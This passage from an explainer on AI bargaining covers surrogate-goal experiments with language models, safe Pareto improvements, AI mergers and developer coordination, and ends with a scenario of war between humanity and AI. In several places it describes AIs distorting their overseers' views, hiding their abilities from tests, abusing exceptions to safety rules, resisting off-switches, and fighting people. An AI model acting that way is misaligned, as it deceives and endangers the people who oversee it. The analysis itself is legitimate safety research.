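An agent can meet the first condition but not the second. Suppose A expects B to accept simulated conflict, so it commits to demanding 60 points. Because its demand doesn't depend on B's decision, A satisfies participation independence. But if A had known that B would decline, it would have demanded only 50. If B declines and demands 50, A's mistaken expectation causes a real fight that would otherwise have been avoided, and B gets 20 points on average instead of 50.

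Participation independence is enough for the 2024 result, in which agents commit independently. Whether agents also need foreknowledge independence is an open question. DiGiovanni calls the definitions of both terms provisional.

The answer affects when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that already has the goal dislikes threats against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. Principals who set the demands before the AI adopts the goal have less reason for restraint, because they know that later threats won't target anything they care about. Oesterheld, whom the agenda quotes, similarly worries that someone who plans to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years might make riskier decisions in the meantime.

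### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company pressures a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend a sum of money spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to decide whether to give in.

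The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** extra training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model checks for a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
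- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** the same procedure, with extra training for the rewriting step.

In the fresh conversation, the model can't see that the original threat was harmless, which might otherwise make it less willing to give in. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to treat both kinds of threat alike.

To measure success, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers from each model per scenario. They compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. They squared the difference and averaged it over the scenarios. A model that gave in to an ordinary threat 40% of the time and to the matching surrogate threat 50% of the time would score 0.01 on that scenario. A perfect score is 0, and an average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

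Fine-tuning produced the closest match, and the three-step method was nearly as good. Prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own earlier answers than with answers from the more capable GPT-4.

A surrogate goal should not affect anything except responses to threats. An agent that wasted its principal's resources on stopping strangers from burning banknotes would be a poor assistant. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could save money from burning but no one was making a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's choices:

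| Method | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | Over 10 |

Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not affect GPT-4's results. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these tests. Overall, the results favor the three-step method, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

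The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Newer models may follow a simple prompt well enough to change the ranking. The three-step method's advantage in limiting side effects is more likely to last, because the method's logic doesn't depend on a particular model.

The experiment tested consistency rather than good judgment. Some models initially refused every threat, which would have made equal treatment trivial, so the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied answers. They also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models often gave in to them.

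The scenarios were also simpler than many real disputes. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. A real business might answer a smear campaign with its own advertisements, but it would have no equivalent response to someone burning their own money. The models faced no live opponent, so the experiment did not test whether a threatener would choose the harmless threat.

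### Would a threatener believe it?

A has good reason to doubt B's surrogate goal. Once A has switched to threatening to burn its own money, B would like its agent to ignore the threat, because that would save B an expected 6 points and B doesn't care about the money. If A suspects that the agent will ignore the threat, A will threaten B's real interests instead. B therefore has to bind itself to the surrogate goal and let A verify it. DiGiovanni suggests that checking which goal B gave its AI may be easier than checking how the AI would respond to every possible commitment, but this too is an open question.

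Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, argue that verifying a representative's altered goals requires a great deal of insight into how it makes decisions. Such insight seems unattainable when the people making the decisions have their own stake in the result. They instead looked for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce those promises.

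In one example, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Before acting, they play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. A lottery with odds fixed in advance then determines what they actually do.

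| | Ordinary dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 chooses navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 chooses navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If both write "navy", they toss a coin. On heads, they both make announcements and get 2 each, and on tails, they go to war and get −10 each, so each gets −4 on average. The other improvements come from arrangements that cover the whole seaway, which is worth more than the disputed part alone.

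Every payoff in the token game is 60% of the ordinary payoff plus 2. This doesn't change how attractive the choices are relative to each other, so each country should write down the choice it would otherwise have made. Neither country expects to do worse in any row, and neither has to prove that it has adopted a new goal.

This credibility limits how much harm the token game can prevent. The countries still care about the real outcome, so they will choose as before only if a clash remains bad for them. A believable surrogate goal would spare the target any harm from a failed threat, but the token game still leads to war half the time when both countries choose "navy". They must also go through with that war, even though both would rather cancel it once the coin has landed. If they expect to cancel it, choosing "navy" becomes less risky, and they may choose differently than they would have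 in the ordinary dispute.

### Choices that rule the method out

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement, but worries that they or their developers will first do something that makes this impossible. For example, an AI might hastily commit to demanding 60% of a resource and fighting anyone who refuses, with no exception for a simulated fight. If surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, an AI could also lose this option by waiting too long.

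Some safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit later conflicts. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. But the AI would have to judge for itself when the exception applied, and a badly motivated AI could abuse it. Because the scenario is so unlikely, the danger of a loophole may well outweigh the benefit.

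Measures that don't weaken any safeguard, such as adding good explanations of safe Pareto improvements to training data, are easier to justify. The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. In DiGiovanni's experience, the models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material.

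## Would more capable AI agents avoid destructive conflict?

Some writers are more optimistic than DiGiovanni. They think sufficiently capable AI agents would hardly ever fight, because such agents could make and keep agreements that people can't.

### The optimistic case

In a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *value handshakes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, each has strong reasons not to fight, even if tempted. It could lose everything, and even if it won, it would have spent resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks and might be too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also do something desperate that destroyed what they were fighting over. They also wouldn't need a war to determine the winner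 if both could predict it.

A values handshake is a proposed form of trade between AIs with different values. In one version, two AIs build a joint successor that serves both sets of goals and give it everything they own. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this with the choice two companies face between trading and merging. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep watching managers who have interests of their own. AIs could avoid this continued monitoring by building a manager that wants exactly what they agreed on. They would have to check it only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

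A joint successor would remove several causes of war. In the two-period example, A attacked because B couldn't promise not to use its future strength. If both had handed everything to a successor, B would have had no future strength to use. The agreement could also last a very long time. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed statement of values and to build institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years.

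Dai suggested that the AIs in any society might therefore choose to merge into a single AI. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live among far more capable AIs much as retirees live in a foreign country, protected by the laws that the AIs use to keep the peace among themselves. In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objected that AIs able to combine their goals would not need such laws.

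### Agreeing on the successor's goals

Dai's successor maximizes a weighted average of the original AIs' utilities, so the AIs have to agree on the weights. In Tomasik's example, a compromise gives the welfarists *w* points and the ecologists 100 − *w*²/100. If the successor gives the welfarists' goal a weight of *λ*, it maximizes

*λw* + (1 − *λ*)(100 − *w*²/100)

and therefore chooses *w* = 50*λ*/(1 − *λ*), as long as that is no more than 100.

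| Weight on the welfarists' goal | Welfarists get | Ecologists get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 55.3% | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| 58.6% | 70.7 | 50 |

At even odds, racing is worth 50 to each side, so both gain from any weight between 50% and 58.6%. Building a successor ensures that the two sides keep their agreement, but they first have to agree on a weight, and they prefer opposite ends of the range.

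Weights work badly when two AIs want the same resource and value every unit equally. If the paperclip maker's goal has a weight of 51% and the staple maker's 49%, the successor turns all the steel into paperclips. The AIs could set the weights by lottery before building the successor, to give each a fair chance of getting everything. Dai pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, also from 2008, that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into another rational AI, yet agree to merge into an irrational one.

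Today's language models have no explicit utility functions to average. More realistically, AIs might negotiate the contents of a jointly trained successor's model spec (a written description of how an AI should behave). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists this among the things AIs might bargain over. But training an AI on a model spec doesn't guarantee that the AI will follow it, so checking the successor would be harder than Dai supposed.

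### Abilities that may arrive too late

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether advanced AIs would avoid conflict without special help. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) In the part of the series about capabilities, Clifton accepts that AIs may become much better than people at proving facts and making commitments, but gives three reasons they might still fight.

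The first is competitive pressure. An AI might know how to build a more transparent successor but need months to do it. If its rival spends those months becoming stronger, the cautious AI could fall dangerously far behind.

AIs may also learn to fight before they learn to make reliable agreements. An early system might be able to launch a devastating cyberattack without being able to inspect a rival's inner workings or design a trustworthy successor. It would then be little better than a human government at solving information and commitment problems. In CoopEval and CT-Bench, language models benefited from contracts that outside software enforced. These results don't show that the models could build such software themselves and trust it in a war.

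The third obstacle might never go away. A civilization of AIs could be so complex that others could only learn how willing it was to fight by running simulations that require a lot of computation. They would also need to know that the data it gave them was real.

The first two obstacles matter most in the early years of advanced AI, and only if several systems have similar power. The optimists could therefore still be right about the distant future. But a war in those years could determine who is left to make agreements later.

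Even agents that could make perfectly credible commitments could still make incompatible demands, because an agent must sometimes commit before it knows what others have committed to. Clifton suggests adding fallbacks, so that if the agents' first demands clash, they bargain over how to resolve the clash, and if that fails, they try another level of bargaining.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges doubts that such procedures can solve the problem completely, because any rule for resolving a clash will favor one side, and the agents can clash over the rule too. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which of many acceptable settlements to choose. They might also have started with different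 assumptions about each other, so that one side took the other's serious threat for a bluff.

Torges acknowledges that advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to look together for a rule they can both accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such AIs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also warns that AIs may bargain poorly by default. These arguments show that intelligence doesn't guarantee peace, but not that clashes would be common. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation method suggests that agents could avoid the worst results without first agreeing on what is fair.

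### How better commitments could do harm

Clifton claims that even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate information and commitment problems, partial improvements in either could increase the losses from conflict. For example, agents whose commitments become more credible may make more threats. Clifton says internal modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports this claim but doesn't describe the models.

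For example, suppose A demands 30 points from each of many targets and would lose 5 points by carrying out a threat. A's commitments only sometimes bind it. At other times, A can back down after a refusal without losing points. The targets know how often each happens. One target in five would lose 100 points if A carried out its threat, and the others would lose 50, but A can't tell which targets are which. A target gives in if it expects to lose more than 30 points by refusing.

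| Chance that A's commitment binds | Who gives in | A's expected gain per threat | Expected destruction per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nobody | −1, so A makes no threats | 0 |
| 50% | One target in five | 4 | 22 |
| 100% | Everyone | 30 | 0 |

At 50%, the most vulnerable targets give in, which is enough to make threats profitable. The other targets refuse, and A carries out half of its threats against them. At 100%, every target gives in, so A destroys nothing, but it takes 30 points from each.

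An improvement from 20% to 50% therefore does harm that a further improvement to 100% would undo. In Dutta's model of uncertain commitment, too, talks fail more often as each side becomes more likely to be stuck with its demand. Neither result shows how long AI systems would remain in the dangerous range, but both are a reason to test how new commitment tools affect threats and demands, rather than assume that more credibility is always better.

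### Conflicts that the principals would reject

Some of these conflicts might not happen if AIs did what their principals wanted. Clifton and colleagues call a conflict unendorsed if it results from a series of AI decisions that none of the principals would approve of after careful reflection. For example, a war is unendorsed if two governments both want peace but their AIs' bargaining leads to war. When a government knowingly orders its AI to start an unjust war, the main problem is instead the government's motives.

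There is a good case that ordinary alignment work would prevent most conflicts that an AI's overseers would not endorse. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its overseers want. Very few overseers want to lose 30 points out of 100 in an avoidable fight, and a capable AI would know that. If it wasn't sure how much risk they would accept, it could ask. It could also warn them against hasty commitments and explain alternatives such as a simulated fight. If AIs reliably did all this, technical work aimed specifically at conflict would add little.

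Clifton and colleagues describe several ways in which consulting the overseers could fail:

- **Early decisions may be irreversible.** Overseers might approve a design that can't prove its intentions or make conditional commitments. Years later, fighting could be the best option that the design allows, although nobody would have chosen that situation.
- **An AI may distort its overseers' views.** Suppose it describes a rival in alarming terms every day because it thinks the information is useful. The overseers might then approve a commitment that they would have rejected after hearing a balanced account.
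- **The overseers may be dead or out of reach.** After a catastrophe, an AI might have to rely on its own understanding of what they wanted. If it has wrongly concluded that they would want revenge, it could prolong a war they would have ended.

Negotiators often assume that anything good for the other side must be bad for their own, a mistake called the fixed-pie error. Clifton points out that an AI that learns from negotiators' behavior could mistake this error for spite.

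Alignment also doesn't give AIs the same goals if their principals disagree. Torges again uses the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe.

Keeping AIs under human control could block some peaceful solutions. Dai argues that an AI humans can shut down or alter seemingly can't merge with one they can't control in the same way. This is a problem mainly if the AIs have to reach an agreement on their own. Their overseers could instead build a successor together and give both sides an off-switch, although each side could then threaten to use it.

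If alignment fails, work on conflict could still be useful. Clifton and colleagues suggest that broad changes to an AI's training might make it less spiteful or less risk-seeking, even if developers can't control its goals precisely. Developers would have to make these changes early, before the AI learned to behave well merely to get through training. For aligned AIs, Clifton and colleagues recommend guidance for human overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage. The aim is to prevent catastrophic early decisions so that the AIs and their overseers could later work out better methods together.

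### Would developers coordinate first?

Torges thinks that developers are better placed than their future AIs to prevent clashes, and that the danger is greatest when companies train their systems separately. An AI learns to deal with partners like those it meets in training, and another company's AI may have learned different habits.

Human cultures differ in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which the mean offer from Western university students was usually 42% to 48%, while mean offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less across cultures than within them, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it.

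Torges models the developers' choice with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. For developers, the choice might be between two standards for how their AIs bargain. With illustrative payoffs, developer A's first:

| | B chooses standard 1 | B chooses standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses standard 1** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
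| **A chooses standard 2** | 0, 0 | 40, 60 |

The result depends on the order in which they choose. If B sees A choose first, B does best to follow, because 40 is better than nothing. Torges expects this when one developer has a clear lead.

In a close race, each agent may have to choose before seeing what the other has done, and the model doesn't determine whether they will match. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its favorite standard 60% of the time. They match only 48% of the time, and each gets 24 points on average, less than it would get if both used the other's favorite.

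Developers who release a series of systems get more chances to match, but also have a reason to hold out. Giving up 40 points in one release is worthwhile if it gains a developer an extra 20 points in each of at least three later releases. In the model, coordination is therefore nearly guaranteed only when one developer is far ahead, and that developer may be powerful enough not to need its rivals' cooperation.

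Torges is more hopeful about real developers because they know so little. If neither can tell which standard will favor it, each standard is worth an expected 50 points to both, so they can talk and pick one. More advanced AIs might be able to calculate who would benefit, and would then have a reason to fight over the choice. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than gaining an advantage, and that negotiators who don't know the best possible deals have more reason to look for better ones than to hold out for the largest share.

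Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes a similar case for wider agreements about power and resources. Very rapid progress in AI may soon reveal who will come out ahead, so the period just before it may be the last in which none of the parties knows. Forethought considers early deals between states or companies the most promising but also the hardest to bring about. It recommends capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake and allowing the parties to void deals that were clearly misconceived.

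Developers who want to prevent clashes between their AI systems could keep the systems separate but make them compatible, for example by coordinating on training environments or on instructions for the people who supervise training. Or they could build one joint system. Torges prefers a joint system because there would be no separate AIs that had to negotiate, developers would find it harder to back out, and the race between them would end. But the developers would have to agree on whose values the system should serve, and by pooling their resources they might develop dangerous AI sooner.

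Compatible systems would probably be easier to arrange than a joint project. Once two developers have adopted the same standard, neither gains by abandoning it, so the agreement needs little enforcement. A joint project needs shared management and continuing supervision. Torges knew of no case of rivals merging their projects just to solve a coordination problem. European countries built the CERN physics laboratory together mainly because it was too expensive for any one of them, and concerns about money and expertise explain other joint projects too.

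Torges thinks a joint system is most likely if there are only a few private developers and they take the stakes seriously. Competing national projects may be much more reluctant. But in March 2026, a reader replied to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that the most valuable early deal would be for the United States and China to build a joint "consensus" AI.

Developers might also make their systems compatible by accident. They could independently correct early versions that interacted badly, or all install the same bargaining software because it worked well. Torges suggests joint tournaments in which companies' systems interact before release. Regulators could also require every new system to pass tests against existing ones. But this requirement would let the first developer set the standard, which might encourage companies to race to be first.

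### War between humanity and AI

A system trained on compatible standards might get along with other AIs and still come into conflict with people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AIs whose goals conflict with ours, who can reason strategically, and who have roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat. Bargaining theory would be no more useful for explaining conflict with much stronger AIs than for explaining why people step on anthills, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

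The AIs wouldn't need a government of their own. Goldstein suggests they could start by cooperating on a small scale, for example by going on strike, and later pool money or protect one another. They could also fight a civil war inside an existing country, and would have a strong motive to do so if people treated them as slaves.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge their chances of winning a war against each other. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well an AI would fight. There has never been a war of this kind, and some weapons, such as biological ones, might not affect AIs at all. AIs may also analyze the same evidence differently from people. Human leaders who think of AI as an obedient tool may not realize that there is anyone to bargain with. They would then be certain of victory, and might offer too little for the AIs to accept a deal.

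A second cause of war is that AIs keep getting stronger. People may want to attack before AIs grow stronger still, and AIs that expect an attack may strike first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in power are the most dangerous, and that AIs could make them by unexpectedly acquiring new abilities or by improving themselves. Some compromises would also shift power, by strengthening AIs that are allowed to improve themselves or weakening AIs that accept an off-switch.

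Finally, Goldstein argues that people and AIs would struggle to keep a war limited. He represents the choice as a stag hunt, here in points out of 100:

| | AIs fight a limited war | AIs fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| **Humans fight a total war** | 30, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each side does best to show restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to recognize them. Schelling's examples include coastlines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to protect. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centers might stand inside human cities. If people can't offer to spare anything comparable,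 they may struggle to persuade AIs to spare human civilians.

### How strong is the case for war?

Each part of Goldstein's argument has an important weakness. People may be able to learn more about an AI than about a foreign army by running copies of it through thousands of simulated crises. However, an AI that recognized the test might hide its abilities. Growing power doesn't always lead to war. Powell's condition implies that many small improvements may be safer than one big jump. The focal-point argument is mainly about how a war would escalate, and gives less reason to expect one to start. The two sides could also agree on artificial limits beforehand if they were able to talk.

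Goldstein also treats AIs and humanity as two sides with opposed interests. He allows for many kinds of AI groups, but some AIs might have more in common with particular people than with other AIs. Those AIs could warn these people about an attack or fight alongside them.

Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to question whether a misaligned superintelligence would take everything from people. If several such AIs exist and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much will lose its people to a rival. An AI with no rivals has a reason to keep people productive, as a dictator who lives on taxes does. An AI with no long-term interest in people may still trade with them if they can withhold their future output.

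This is a serious objection to the idea that conflicting goals must end in destruction, but it depends on people having something valuable to offer AIs. If AIs could produce the same things more cheaply without people, they would have much less reason to hold back.

Peace might not be good for people either. Suppose AIs have a 99% chance of winning 100 points in a war, but fighting would lose them 1 point whether or not they win. They would then expect 98 points from fighting and reject any deal that gives them less, so people could get at most 2. People's welfare would then depend much more on what the AIs value than on whether both sides can avoid a war.

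Goldstein proposes acting before the gap becomes so large. His suggestions include better tests of military abilities, limits on how fast AI improves, and property rights that would let AIs trade with people. He also suggests political rights for AIs, or a democratic AI state, because democracies rarely fight one another. But he warns that other foundations of human peace may not carry over to AI, and the peace between democracies may not either.

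People could create focal points by giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of AI computers that people would destroy if AIs destroyed that city. A territory would give both sides a clear border to respect. But it would also give the AIs a secure base, which could shift power towards them and tempt people to attack first.
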